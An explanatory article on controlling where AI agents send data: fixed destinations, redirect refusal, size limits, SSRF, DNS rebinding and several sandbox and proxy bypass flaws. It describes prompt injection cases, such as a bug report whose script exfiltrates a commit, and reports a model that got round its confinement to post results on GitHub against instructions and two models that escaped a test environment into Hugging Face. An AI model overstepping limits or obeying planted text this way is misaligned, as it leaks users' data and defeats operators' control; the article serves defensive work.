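# Limiting where AI agents can send data: fixed destinations, redirect refusal and request size limits

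## How an agent's web request works and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web fetcher or a command line, over several steps. An agent diagnosing a program crash might open a documentation page, download a software library and run a test, and each of those actions can send a message to another machine. An outbound request is any network message that leaves the agent's environment. Most outbound requests are harmless, and the agent could do little without them. But agents often work with private material such as source code, email and passwords, and they often run on machines that can reach systems closed to the public. One badly chosen request can send private data to a stranger or operate a system that nobody meant the agent to touch. Operators can limit the danger by fixing the destinations in advance, refusing redirects from one destination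 to another, and capping the size of each request.

### From the model's text to a server's log

A language model produces only text. To fetch a page, it writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and ordinary software around the model reads the call and runs the tool. For their experiments in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket assistant whose model has a single tool. The tool takes a web address, requests whatever is there, cuts the reply to a fixed length and returns it to the model. It accepts any address, a weakness the researchers left in on purpose.

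Before it can send anything, the software has to take the address apart. Berners-Lee et al. (2005), in *RFC 3986*, the internet standard for addresses, define the parts. In the invented address `https://docs.example.com:443/guides/install?version=3#linux` they are these:

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | Sets the protocol, here encrypted web traffic |
| Host | docs.example.com | Names the machine or service to contact |
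| Port | 443 | Picks a service on that host; https uses 443 by default |
| Path | /guides/install | Identifies a page or file on the host |
| Query | version=3 | Passes extra values to the host |
| Fragment | linux | Marks a place in the page; the client keeps it and does not send it |

The software needs a numerical address to connect to, so it first looks up the host's name through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory. It sends the query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for others. Unless the resolver has the answer cached, it forwards the query towards the servers responsible for that domain. A DNS lookup is therefore itself an outbound request, sent before any web traffic. Whoever runs a domain's name servers can see which names are looked up under it, and the sender can put chosen text in those names. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security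 Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that operators confine lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This helps only if the resolver filters or at least records queries, because a resolver that forwards every query also forwards any text the sender put in the name.

Once the software has a numerical address, it opens a connection, encrypts it if the address is https, and sends the request. The sample in Flavio Copes' *Anatomy of a request* shows that a request in the older HTTP/1.1 format is a few lines of readable text. It starts with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), followed by the path and query. The next lines are headers, which are labelled lines that give the host, the format of the content and similar details. After an empty line there may be a body, which can hold a form, a file or anything else. The server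 parses the message, acts on it and returns a status code and usually some content. The tool passes that content to the model, which uses it to determine the next step.

Encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers along the route, but the recipient can still read it. Daniel Miessler's *Never Send Sensitive Information in the URL, Even Over HTTPS* (2015) warns programmers that servers often log the addresses clients request, and that nobody can be sure where those logs end up.

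The warning matters because a web address can carry a message. MDN's *What is a URL?* compares a web address to a postal one, with the domain as the town and the path as the building, but a postal address seldom contains the letter. Suppose an agent that manages someone's calendar requests `https://weather.example.net/forecast?city=Leeds&note=oncology-14-May`. The weather site needs only the city, but it also receives the note, and anyone who reads its log can learn that a person in Leeds probably has a cancer appointment on 14 May. This happens even if the site has no page at that address, because it receives the full address before it returns an error. A query can also hold part of any file, because the addressing standard includes a way to write any byte as a percent sign and two digits or letters.

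A tool that only reads the web can therefore also send data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes attackers who try to make a model load an address containing private details. The user may see nothing, because the request can come from an embedded image or a link preview. The problem has existed since at least early 2023, when, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blog's author told OpenAI about a leak that needed no click from the user and received little response. The author also reported it to Microsoft, which changed Bing Chat in May 2023 so that it generally no longer loaded images.

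### Private data going out, and internal systems within reach

Exfiltration means sending private data to a party not entitled to it. Coding agents are well placed to do this because they usually run with the same permissions as the developer who started them. According to NVIDIA's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, a developer's machine tends to hold source code, files of API tokens (passwords that programs use with one another), and the keys the developer uses to log in to other machines. A leaked key is worse than a leaked document because it gives access to other systems.

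A request can also do damage because of where it goes, regardless of what data it carries. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means inducing a trusted machine to send a request to a place that only it can reach. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the classic example of a website that fetches images from any address a visitor supplies. If the visitor supplies an address on the company's internal network, which they could not open from home, the company's server fetches it and passes the result back. The flaw predates agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, added it to its list of the ten main risks with *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021), after it came first in a survey of practitioners. An agent's web fetcher works the same way, except that the address reaches it through a model instead of a form.

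The targets usually have private addresses, which work only inside a machine, an office or a cloud network. These include loopback addresses, which a machine uses to connect to itself. OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024) points out that programs that accept connections only from their own machine often require no password. SSRF exploits that trust. TicketOracle has an administrative interface of this kind. Outsiders can't connect to it, but the assistant runs on the same machine and can list users' personal details or delete an account just by fetching the right address. Some of the interface's addresses carry out the deletion but return an empty reply, so an SSRF attack can succeed without the attacker seeing any data. MDN adds that an attacker who never sees the reply can still learn something from the status code or the response time.

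The metadata service is a particularly valuable target in cloud networks. Large providers run it at a fixed private address that each rented machine can reach. Programs on the machine use it to learn about their own set-up and to collect temporary credentials for the customer's storage, databases and other services. An attacker who steers an agent to that address and gets the reply back can then use the credentials without the agent. r0han's study notes on web security give the theft of access tokens from this service as the cloud example of SSRF, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list metadata services among the addresses that a network should block unless the operator has a clear reason to allow them.

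Operators need to distinguish these harms because a defence against one can fail to stop the other. A rule that blocks private addresses protects internal systems but still lets an agent upload a password file to a public site. A filter that scans outgoing requests for secrets would have caught nothing in TicketOracle's case, because the request to the administrative interface contained no secret and the assistant disclosed the users' details in its chat reply.

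### How a bad request comes about

Security guidance discusses prompt injection more than any other cause. In prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats some of the text it reads as instructions. This text can be in web pages, emails, a software project's files or change history, or replies from other tools.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, illustrates the risk with a bug report. A user asks Codex to fix an issue that someone has filed on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep and discuss their code. According to the report, a script produces an error, and the reader should run it and supply the output. Codex runs the script, which sends the project's latest commit, the most recently saved set of changes, to an outside server. OpenAI describes the loss as the commit's message, though a command like the one in the example normally prints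 the changed lines of code too. The report contains no order to ignore previous instructions and nothing that looks hostile. A conscientious programmer would run the script, and the user had in effect asked Codex to do so.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving something away. One example is an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and tells the assistant that it has full authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or normal do poorly against such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the context that exposes it. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink,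 which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Controls on outbound requests narrow the sink without affecting the source.

An agent can also send data to the wrong place with no attacker involved. It might misspell a host, or paste a whole configuration file, including a password, into a public website that checks such files for errors. It might write a program that puts an access token in a URL's query string, which Miessler warned human programmers against. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes harm from merely inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. But its main network rule, which blocks connections except to known destinations, would still stop many of these mistakes because it applies regardless of intent.

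An agent may also overstep its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, the company told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got round the limits on its environment and published them on GitHub, because it was working on a public benchmark whose instructions called for that. Nobody had planted those instructions to mislead it. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it and used the method in their own entries. Disclosure is hard to undo, which is a reason to stop a request before it leaves rather than only look for it in the records afterwards.

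### Why the rule belongs outside the model

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, telling it to fetch only from listed addresses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this approach. Their stricter prompt stopped every attempt that an attacker made directly in the chat, but it failed for one of seven models when the attacker planted a concert review with a notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown.

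That failure happens because the model receives the operator's list and the attacker's claim about the list in one stream of text, and has to determine which to follow. A program that compares an address with a stored list doesn't use the review, so it has no such judgement to make. The same researchers recommend going further and not letting the model supply addresses at all. Instead, the model names an event, and the software checks that the event exists and builds the address. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and had to train them specifically to do better.

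The model's own resistance still helps. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model has been trained to refuse. For the rest, it compares the model to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer gives the clerk rules but expects some customers to fool the clerk anyway, so a separate system caps the refunds. Another common safeguard is to have a person approve each request, but NVIDIA warns that people who see many approval prompts start to accept them without reading them.

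Where the software rule sits also matters, because a check inside the web-fetching tool covers only that tool. If the agent has a command line, it can start another program that makes its own connections, which the check does not cover. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce limits beneath every program the agent might start, and suggests a proxy as one way to apply an allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. An egress proxy is an intermediary that applies the rules to outbound requests, and it gives this protection only if the network offers no way around it. Software rules can also fail through a bug or a wrong setting, and the model in the Slack case needed about an hour to find a vulnerability in its confinement. But engineers can fix such a bug once for every model that runs behind the rule, while susceptibility to persuasive text varies between models in ways an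 application's operator does not control.

The three controls act at different points in a request. Domain pinning restricts a tool to one destination, or a short allowlist, that the operator sets and the model cannot change. The software refuses any other host before looking up its name. A server may reply by telling the client to repeat its request at another address, and with redirect refusal the client stops instead of following. A size limit caps how much data the address, headers and body can hold, so a request that does reach the wrong recipient discloses less data.

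## Fixing the destination: what is permitted and how it is checked

Domain pinning requires that only the operator can change the list of permitted destinations. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can name extra hosts that a command needs, and a second model reviews them. Approval lasts only for that command, but this is still not pinning, because the two models decide where data can go. An operator who wants pinning can make the list strict, so that Claude Code refuses such additions.

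### From a single destination to a blocklist

In the strictest form of pinning, the programmer writes the destination into the tool and the model supplies only a value, such as the event name in the design that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend. The programmer must encode that value as plain data so that no character in it alters the rest of the address. After running a browser agent on real accounts for a year, Vardanyan (2025) argues in *Building Browser Agents* for narrow tools with limits set in code. On this view, even a 1% rate of successful attacks is too high for an agent that can open a user's bank and email. The drawback of narrow tools is that somebody has to build one for each job.

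A list of exact hosts is looser. The model can choose among the entries, but an entry for `docs.example.com` does not cover `api.example.com`. A list that also covers subdomains, the hosts whose names end in a permitted domain, is looser still. Operators often write these entries with a wildcard, as in `*.example.com`. A wildcard entry covers hosts that don't exist yet, so anyone who can create a subdomain can create a permitted destination. This risk is small when the domain is a company's own, but large when it belongs to a hosting firm that gives each customer a subdomain.

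The same entry can permit different hosts in different products. In Codex, `example.com` permits only that host, according to *Agent approvals & security*, part of OpenAI's Codex manual. In Docker's web fetcher for agents, the same entry also permits every subdomain, according to Docker's *Fetch Tool*. An operator who copies a list unchanged from Codex to Docker therefore permits more hosts. Products also differ in the wildcards they accept. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, rejects a lone `*` and also `*.com`, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. Codex accepts a lone `*`, which permits any public host that the operator has not denied.

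A blocklist lets the tool contact any destination except those listed. This is not pinning, because an attacker can register a new, unlisted domain. A blocklist can still be useful for excluding specific destinations that an allowlist would otherwise permit. Codex supports using both lists together and lets a denial override a permission, whereas Docker's fetcher accepts only one or the other.

Certificate pinning has a similar name to domain pinning but is a different control; domain pinning limits which hosts a client can contact. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that ties its host name to a cryptographic key. A client normally accepts any certificate that a recognised authority has signed for that name. With certificate pinning, the client also stores the key or certificate it expects and refuses a server that presents another. A banking app might do this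 in case someone tricks an authority into signing a false certificate. The check confirms that the app has reached the real bank, but it doesn't stop the app from contacting other hosts.

### The check, step by step

A host name is a series of labels separated by dots, such as `docs`, `example` and `com` in `docs.example.com`. Authority runs from right to left, so whoever holds `example.com` decides which names exist under it, and a reliable check of a host name uses that structure.

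1. Parse the address once. The software splits the address into scheme, host, port and path, and refuses any scheme or port that the operator has not approved. It then builds the outgoing request from those same parts. If a second piece of code reads the original text again, the two can disagree about which part is the host.
2. Normalise the host. One host can have several spellings, so the software converts capitals to small letters, removes a final dot, and puts numerical addresses and names in other scripts into a single standard form.
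3. Match whole labels. The software compares the host with each entry, label by label. `docs.example.com` falls under `*.example.com`, but `badexample.com` does not, although it ends in the same letters. If no entry matches, the software refuses at once, before a DNS lookup can carry anything out.
4. Resolve the name. The checking software does the lookup itself and refuses the request if the lookup fails.
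5. Reject private addresses. Whoever runs a domain's name servers can point a public name at a machine inside the operator's network. The software therefore examines every numerical address that the lookup returned, even for a host on the list.
6. Connect to the very address that passed. If another component looks up the name again, it may get a different answer. An attacker who arranges for the answer to change between check and connection is using DNS rebinding.
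7. Verify the certificate. The server has to prove that it holds a valid certificate for the permitted host name. Only then does the software send the path, headers and body.

Suppose the operator's list has one entry, `docs.example.com` on port 443, and the agent asks for `https://Docs.Example.com./guides/install`. The software extracts the host and normalises it to `docs.example.com`, which matches the entry. The lookup returns 203.0.113.20, a public address. The software connects to that address, confirms that the certificate is for `docs.example.com`, and requests the page. If the lookup had returned 10.0.5.20, an internal network address, the software would have stopped before connecting.

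Now suppose the model produces the wrong name and requests `https://docs-example.com/guides/install`. The URL parses and its host is already in standard form, but the host has two labels, `docs-example` and `com`, and the entry has three. The software refuses the request before making any lookup, so the owner of `docs-example.com` receives no sign of the attempt.

Domain names that look alike to a person are a related hazard. Anthropic warns that replacing the first letter of `amazon.com` with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same produces a different domain. A sound comparison treats the two as different, so an allowlist with the correct entry blocks the Cyrillic version. However, an operator can paste the wrong version into the list, or a user can approve it at a prompt. Anthropic therefore recommends plain ASCII names, which use only the basic Latin letters, digits and hyphens.

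Products differ most in how they treat private addresses, partly because many companies want agents to reach internal sites. By default, Docker's fetcher refuses loopback addresses, internal network ranges and the cloud metadata range. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to loopback addresses, the metadata range or the machine's own addresses, but it lets a permitted office host resolve to an internal network. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell lets a host resolve to an internal network if the operator has listed it by its exact name. A host that matches only a wildcard may do so only if the operator approves the address range, and no setting opens loopback or the metadata range.

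Ensuring that the connection goes to the same address that passed the check is harder. Docker's fetcher tests the address as it connects, so DNS cannot return a different one between the check and the connection. It makes an exception for Docker's own hosts, which it may reach through a separate proxy with its own rules. Codex looks up the hostname before connecting and blocks it if it resolves to a private address or the lookup fails. OpenAI describes this as a best-effort check that reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, and advises operators who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower network layer.

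### Where the check runs

An operator can place such a check in the tool's own code, in an egress proxy, in the operating system or in a network firewall. The location determines what information about a request the check can use and how easily a program can avoid it.

| Place | What it can examine | Can a program on the agent's machine go around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code | The full address, headers and body, before encryption | Yes, by making its own connection |
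| Egress proxy | Host and port; also path, headers and body if the proxy decrypts traffic | Yes, if only an environment variable points to the proxy; no, if the proxy is the only route |
| Operating system | The program, and the numerical address and port it connects to | Only through a flaw or with administrator rights |
| Network firewall | Numerical addresses and ports for every machine behind it | Only if the machine has another connection |

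An environment variable is a named setting that a program may read when it starts. By convention, HTTPS_PROXY holds the address of a proxy, and tools such as curl, npm and git send their traffic there. Plain ssh (a tool for logging in to other machines) and most database drivers ignore the variable. On an ordinary machine, programs that ignore it connect directly, without any check. An agent with a command line can also avoid the check by clearing the variable.

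Claude Code also uses environment variables to point commands to its proxy, but it runs them in a sandbox, a confined environment that stops them from connecting to outside hosts directly. On Linux, the sandbox gives each command a separate network namespace, which is a private copy of the system's networking with no link to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A program that ignores the variables therefore can't bypass the proxy, but it can't reach permitted hosts either.

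OpenShell goes further in some set-ups by using virtual machines that have no network device. A private channel carries each connection request to a supervisor outside the machine, which applies the rules. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the barrier depends on a network plug-in that enforces the cluster's rules, so NVIDIA tells operators to check that theirs does.

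*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, scores 26 products on their defences, including the network boundary. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, a vendor in this market, explains the five grades of strength. Zero means no enforcement. One is for a proxy that a program can ignore, and two is for software that the program cannot bypass but an operator can reconfigure. Three is for limits that the operating system's kernel applies irreversibly, and four is for a sandbox in which the resource does not exist, such as one with no network device. Most scores came from reading documentation rather than testing, so they describe intended designs.

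A boundary can get a high grade even if the proxy behind it is insecure. The same piece discusses two OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The approved way out was a single proxy, and a previously unknown flaw in it let the models run their own code. Removing every other route makes the proxy the one piece of software that has to withstand attack.

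A proxy also has less information about a request than a tool does. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic that follows. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this through domain fronting, in which the connection names a permitted host while the encrypted request inside names another host on the same shared infrastructure. OpenShell's proxy decrypts traffic by default and requires the two names to match. To decrypt the traffic, it presents its own certificate to the program, but a program that uses certificate pinning will normally reject that certificate. An operator may then have to exempt the connection from decryption, which prevents the proxy from comparing the names.

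Network firewalls can cover every program on every machine, but the simpler ones compare only numerical addresses, so somebody has to translate the list of hosts into addresses and keep those addresses current. Many sites also share addresses, so a rule that admits one site may admit others at the same address. OpenAI describes its firewall script for running Codex in a container as a starting point. Operators who rely on it for isolation should add protection against DNS rebinding and refresh the addresses as DNS records expire.

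### What current products permit

Codex has different defaults for OpenAI's cloud and for a developer's machine. In the cloud, set-up scripts have full internet access so that they can install software, but the agent that runs afterwards has none unless the operator turns it on. OpenAI removes the secrets stored for that environment before the agent starts. An operator who turns on access chooses an empty list of allowed domains, a preset list for common dependencies, or the whole internet. Most of the preset's 71 domains serve software packages, but it also includes github.com and google.com, where outsiders can store material. Operators can also restrict the kinds of request the agent makes, for example by allowing only those that fetch pages.

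On a developer's machine, commands have no network access by default. One setting turns access on, and a separate setting, also off by default, starts the proxy that enforces the list of allowed hosts. If an operator turns on access but not the proxy, commands can use the network without restriction. With both on, the list starts empty, and commands can't reach any external host until the operator adds it.

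The filters that apply to Claude depend on which product and tool makes the request. The Claude Code sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. When it is on, its list of allowed hosts starts empty, and the first attempt to contact a new host normally brings up a prompt. The strict setting blocks new hosts instead of prompting, and administrators can lock the list to stop developers adding to it. The list does not limit Claude Code's built-in web fetcher, which follows separate permission rules, so an operator who writes only the sandbox list may wrongly believe that it restricts the fetcher too. However, a rule that lets the fetcher open a site also adds that site to the sandbox's list. In Claude Desktop, when another company's cloud service supplies the model, the sandbox list does govern fetching, according to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*.

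Programmers who build on Claude directly can use a different web fetch tool, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. The late-2025 version accepts a list of either permitted or blocked domains. Each entry includes subdomains, and an entry can also name part of a site, such as `example.com/blog`. Regardless of the list, the tool opens only addresses that a user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, so the model cannot build a new address that contains private data. However, a page written by an attacker could still supply the next link. Anthropic says that some risk remains and suggests using a list of permitted domains, or turning the tool off, where leaks are a concern.

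Docker's fetcher compares the text of the host with the list before it makes any network call. It ignores capitalization and trailing dots, and it matches whole labels. It does not convert every alternative form of an IP address, so Docker advises anyone who blocks a particular address to list its other forms or block it at the network level. This weakness affects blocklists much more than allowlists, because with an allowlist the fetcher refuses any form it can't match to an entry.

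OpenShell's rules also specify which executables may use each destination, and its proxy refuses a connection unless the host, port and program all match. An example in NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* lets the installers pip and uv reach the two hosts that serve Python packages, so an agent's request to the same hosts with curl would fail. OpenShell also records a cryptographic digest of each executable when it first runs, and refuses access if a different file later appears under the same name.

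The pairing helps most when the program does one job. NVIDIA's reference example permits Node, which runs JavaScript programs, to read from GitHub's API. Any script the agent writes and runs with Node would have the same permission. The pairing limits which programs can reach a host, but it can't distinguish a good script from a bad one run by the same program.

### The cost in blocked work and approvals

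A short list blocks legitimate work as well as leaks. OpenAI says finding the right domains for Codex may take "some trial and error". In the Python example, the installer needs one host for the package index and another for the files, so if an operator permits only `pypi.org`, installations fail for no obvious reason. Other failures are unrelated to the list. Most database drivers cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host, and the check on private addresses blocks a development site whose name points to the developer's own machine.

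The usual fixes for tools that don't work in a sandbox weaken the control. Claude Code lets an operator exclude a command from the sandbox, and an excluded command runs with the user's full access. On macOS, for example, git cannot reach a server over ssh from inside the sandbox. If the operator excludes git's network commands instead of switching to https, those commands can upload files to any host, including hosts that are not on the permitted list.

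The alternative is to ask a person each time. Anthropic says constant prompts slow work, keep the agent from working independently and lead to approval fatigue, in which users approve requests carelessly. NVIDIA also warns of approval fatigue. Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts because commands that stay within its limits can run without one. But each new host can still trigger a prompt, and the approvals accumulate. A user who tells Claude Code not to ask again permits the host in future sessions, and an approval in OpenShell lasts until someone destroys the sandbox and creates another. The list of permitted hosts can therefore grow from five to fifty without anyone reviewing it as a whole.

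Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a model as the reviewer instead of the user. Claude Code does this in its automatic mode, and Codex can send a blocked network request to a reviewing agent. This saves the user work, and a model that reads the command may catch a transfer that a tired person would approve. But the check then loses the advantage of not depending on a model's judgement.

NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. Each log entry gives the host, port, program and reason for the refusal. This suits repeated work, since an operator can settle the list of permitted destinations once and then lock it. The operator needs to read the log carefully, though, because if a planted instruction misled the agent during the trial, the log will include the attacker's host alongside legitimate ones such as package servers.

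### The argument for the controls

The case for the three controls has four premises:

1. Every request passes a check that identifies its true destination.
2. No hostile party can read what a permitted destination receives.
3. A request ends where it was approved to go.
4. If one of these fails, a size limit bounds the loss.

If the first three premises hold, an agent that an attacker has completely fooled still cannot send the attacker anything in a web request. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement, so a better attack on the model does not weaken it. The fourth premise limits what the agent can disclose if any of the others fails.

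The premises rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test whether a check reads addresses correctly, whether any program has a route around it, and whether the software follows redirects. No proxy setting can establish whether a hostile party can read what a permitted site receives, because that depends on someone else's service and can change without notice. NVIDIA therefore treats every permitted destination as a potential route for exfiltration, and Anthropic leaves it to the user to permit only trusted domains, citing github.com as an entry that is too broad.

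As a fallback, the size limit restricts how much data can leak, but it does little against requests that cause damage on arrival, since an instruction to delete an account on an internal system takes only a few characters. A program that finds a way around the proxy also escapes any size limit enforced there. A limit in the proxy can still reduce the loss when an attacker can read what is sent to a permitted site, because those requests still pass through the proxy. To contain the loss from a bypass, the operator needs a second limit elsewhere, such as a network firewall that caps the total traffic leaving the machine.

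## When the check misreads the destination or is not running

The argument for the three controls depends on every request passing a check that identifies its true destination. Documented cases from Anthropic, GitLab and Amazon Web Services (AWS) show how this can fail. The check can compare names too loosely, or interpret a name differently from the program that makes the connection. The software can keep running without the check when something is missing. Traffic can also leave by a route the check doesn't cover.

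### Comparing only part of a name

Claude Code's web fetcher can open sites on a trusted list, such as `docs.python.org`, without asking the user. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the fetcher used to check only whether an address started with a trusted name. This was unsafe because the owner of `example.net` can create `docs.python.org.example.net`, which starts with the trusted name but has nothing to do with Python. An attacker could have used such an address to receive requests that the user never approved.

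The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24052 in a public catalogue of software flaws and affected every version of Claude Code before 1.0.111. When the advisory appeared on 3 February 2026, users with automatic updates already had the fixed version, but those who updated by hand still had to install it. The flaw scored 7.1 out of 10 for severity, which counts as high. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, attributes that score to GitHub and gives no assessment of its own. It also files the flaw under open redirects, which are pages on a legitimate site that forward visitors elsewhere, although the fault was in a text comparison. A security team searching NVD for faulty comparisons could therefore miss it.

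Comparing whole labels, starting from the right, fixes this kind of error. Punctuation in the list can matter too. In AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, a guide to filtering agents' traffic with the company's network firewall, each entry begins with a dot, as in `.wikipedia.org`, so that it also covers subdomains. AWS lists a missing dot among the reasons the firewall might block a site the operator meant to permit. Operators soon hear about that mistake because it stops somebody's work. They have to look deliberately for a comparison that is too loose, because every legitimate request still succeeds.

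### Two programs reading one name differently

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a flaw in how Claude Code's sandbox proxy handled host names containing a null byte, a character with the value zero. The proxy's filter checked the whole name against the list of permitted domains and found a match at the end. The operating system treated the null byte as the end of the name, so it connected to the host named before that byte. Matching whole labels from the right would not have helped, because the labels at the end did match an entry. The programmers had assumed that the filter and the operating system would extract the same host from a name.

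The proxy had the flaw for more than five months, starting on 20 October 2025, when Anthropic made the sandbox generally available. Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported the flaw, says it lasted until Claude Code 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic says it published the fix in its sandbox library's code on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March.

Guan objects that Anthropic did not tell users about the flaw. Anthropic gave it no CVE number, did not mention it in the release notes, and marked his report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it appreciated his work, but that its security team had found and fixed the problem before he submitted his report on 3 April. If Anthropic's dates are right, it found the flaw first, but Guan's complaint that users heard nothing still stands. Anyone following changes to the library's code could read the fix, but few operators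 do that. A team that had run an older version with passwords within the agent's reach needed a notice to know that it should check its logs and perhaps replace those passwords. Software that scans a company's systems for known flaws also depends on published advisories, so it can't warn about a flaw without one.

An attacker would still have needed a way to make the agent send the malformed name. Guan suggests prompt injection, such as an attack he had disclosed earlier that used GitHub comments and titles to hijack several companies' coding agents. Combined with the flaw, such an attack could have exposed credentials and access tokens.

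The general fix is to reject any name containing characters that are invalid in host names before comparing it with the allowlist. The software should then connect using the same value that passed the comparison. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic draws a wider lesson about custom-built software. The widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable, while the custom proxy that applied the allowlist had failed. Anthropic was writing about a different incident, in which data left through a permitted site, but the null-byte flaw fits the same pattern.

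#### DNS rebinding

The checking software and the web client can also disagree about a destination because they look up the same name at different times. Whoever runs a domain's name servers chooses which address they return and how long other machines should remember it, which can be a few seconds. Suppose the checking software looks up a host, receives a public address and approves the request. The web client then looks up the same host and receives an address inside the operator's private network. Both answers came from the proper source, but the client connects to a machine that the check would have refused, because the test for private addresses was applied only to the first answer. This is called DNS rebinding.

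Domain pinning makes rebinding much harder, because the attacker needs control over the DNS records of a host on the list. With a blocklist, the attacker can use any newly registered domain. An attacker could still gain control of a listed host's records if a wildcard entry covers a hosting firm whose customers set their own records, or if the owner of a listed domain lets its registration lapse. Https also helps, because the internal machine would have to present a valid certificate for the public name, which it normally doesn't have. A fetcher that accepts plain http lacks this protection for those requests.

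The fix is to look up the name once, test every address returned, and connect to one that passed. Docker's fetcher gets the same protection by testing the address as it connects. The problem returns if any later component looks up the name again, including a proxy further along the route, unless that proxy also tests addresses.

#### The name a firewall reads

When a client opens an encrypted connection, it sends the host name it wants before encryption begins, so that a server with many sites can choose the right certificate. The name is in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). In the design AWS describes, an agent's browser has no direct route to the internet. A firewall reads the SNI field in each connection and forwards the traffic if the name matches the allowlist.

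The firewall identifies the destination by the name the client announces, not by the IP address, so a program could get through by announcing a permitted host while connecting to another machine. This differs from domain fronting, in which the announced name does match the address. A well-behaved client would detect a false name when it verified the server's certificate. A program that an attacker controls can skip that check, and a firewall that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't verify the certificate itself.

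AWS acknowledges this weakness and recommends that high-security systems also filter DNS or add rules based on numerical addresses for the most important blocked destinations. A DNS filter stops an agent from looking up the address of a blocked host. But AWS's *Network architecture*, part of a sample design, warns that such a filter does not prevent connections made straight to a numerical address, which need no lookup. A proxy that every connection must use gives more protection, provided it looks up the approved name itself and chooses the address from the answer. The program then cannot pair a permitted name with an address of its own.

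A firewall that reads the announced name also has to let the connection begin before the client sends that name, so AWS tells operators not to choose the stricter default that drops the first packet. Whoever runs a refused host can therefore see that somebody tried to connect, whereas a check in the tool's own code can refuse the request before any message leaves.

### Running without the check

An operator who wants an agent to have no network access would naturally leave the list of permitted hosts empty. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, did not properly enforce the network sandbox in this case before version 0.0.16. Code inside the sandbox could make requests outside it, so the strictest policy gave the least protection. Commands that used the network kept working, so nothing prompted the operator to investigate.

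Programs often treat an empty list and a missing list alike, and a missing list can reasonably mean that the operator has set no restriction. A security control should either give the two separate meanings or refuse everything in both cases. A control fails open if it allows traffic when it is missing, broken or wrongly set, and fails closed if it stops traffic in those cases.

Claude Code received the fix on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. An advisory followed in early December, but its CVE number is for the library, not Claude Code. Guan, who did not discover this flaw, objects that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. A team that had used the setting since 20 October received no warning, either in the five weeks before the fix or afterwards, that its sandbox had been "effectively off".

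GitLab lists an official severity score of only 2.3 out of 10 for this flaw, against 7.1 for the flaw in the web fetcher's comparison. The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, so they are not strictly comparable. But the lower one assumes that an attacker needs access to the machine and high privileges there, which fits agents badly. A coding agent already runs on the machine with its developer's permissions, and a planted instruction may be enough to make it run the attacker's code.

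#### When the sandbox cannot start

GitLab, which hosts software projects and automates work on them, uses the same Anthropic library to sandbox its own agents' automated jobs, which it calls flows. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox can start only if the flow's container image (the package of software in which the job runs) includes the library and the job has the privileges to create separate namespaces. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway, without the sandbox.

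In that case none of the network lists apply, including those that an administrator has set for a whole organisation, so the flow can reach any destination its runner can. Unlike the empty-list flaw, this is a documented choice, and GitLab says its purpose is to keep flows running. The job's log contains a warning, but an unattended job may finish before anyone reads it. An administrator can also set an allowlist and still see it in GitLab's settings while a project with an unsuitable image runs without any restriction.

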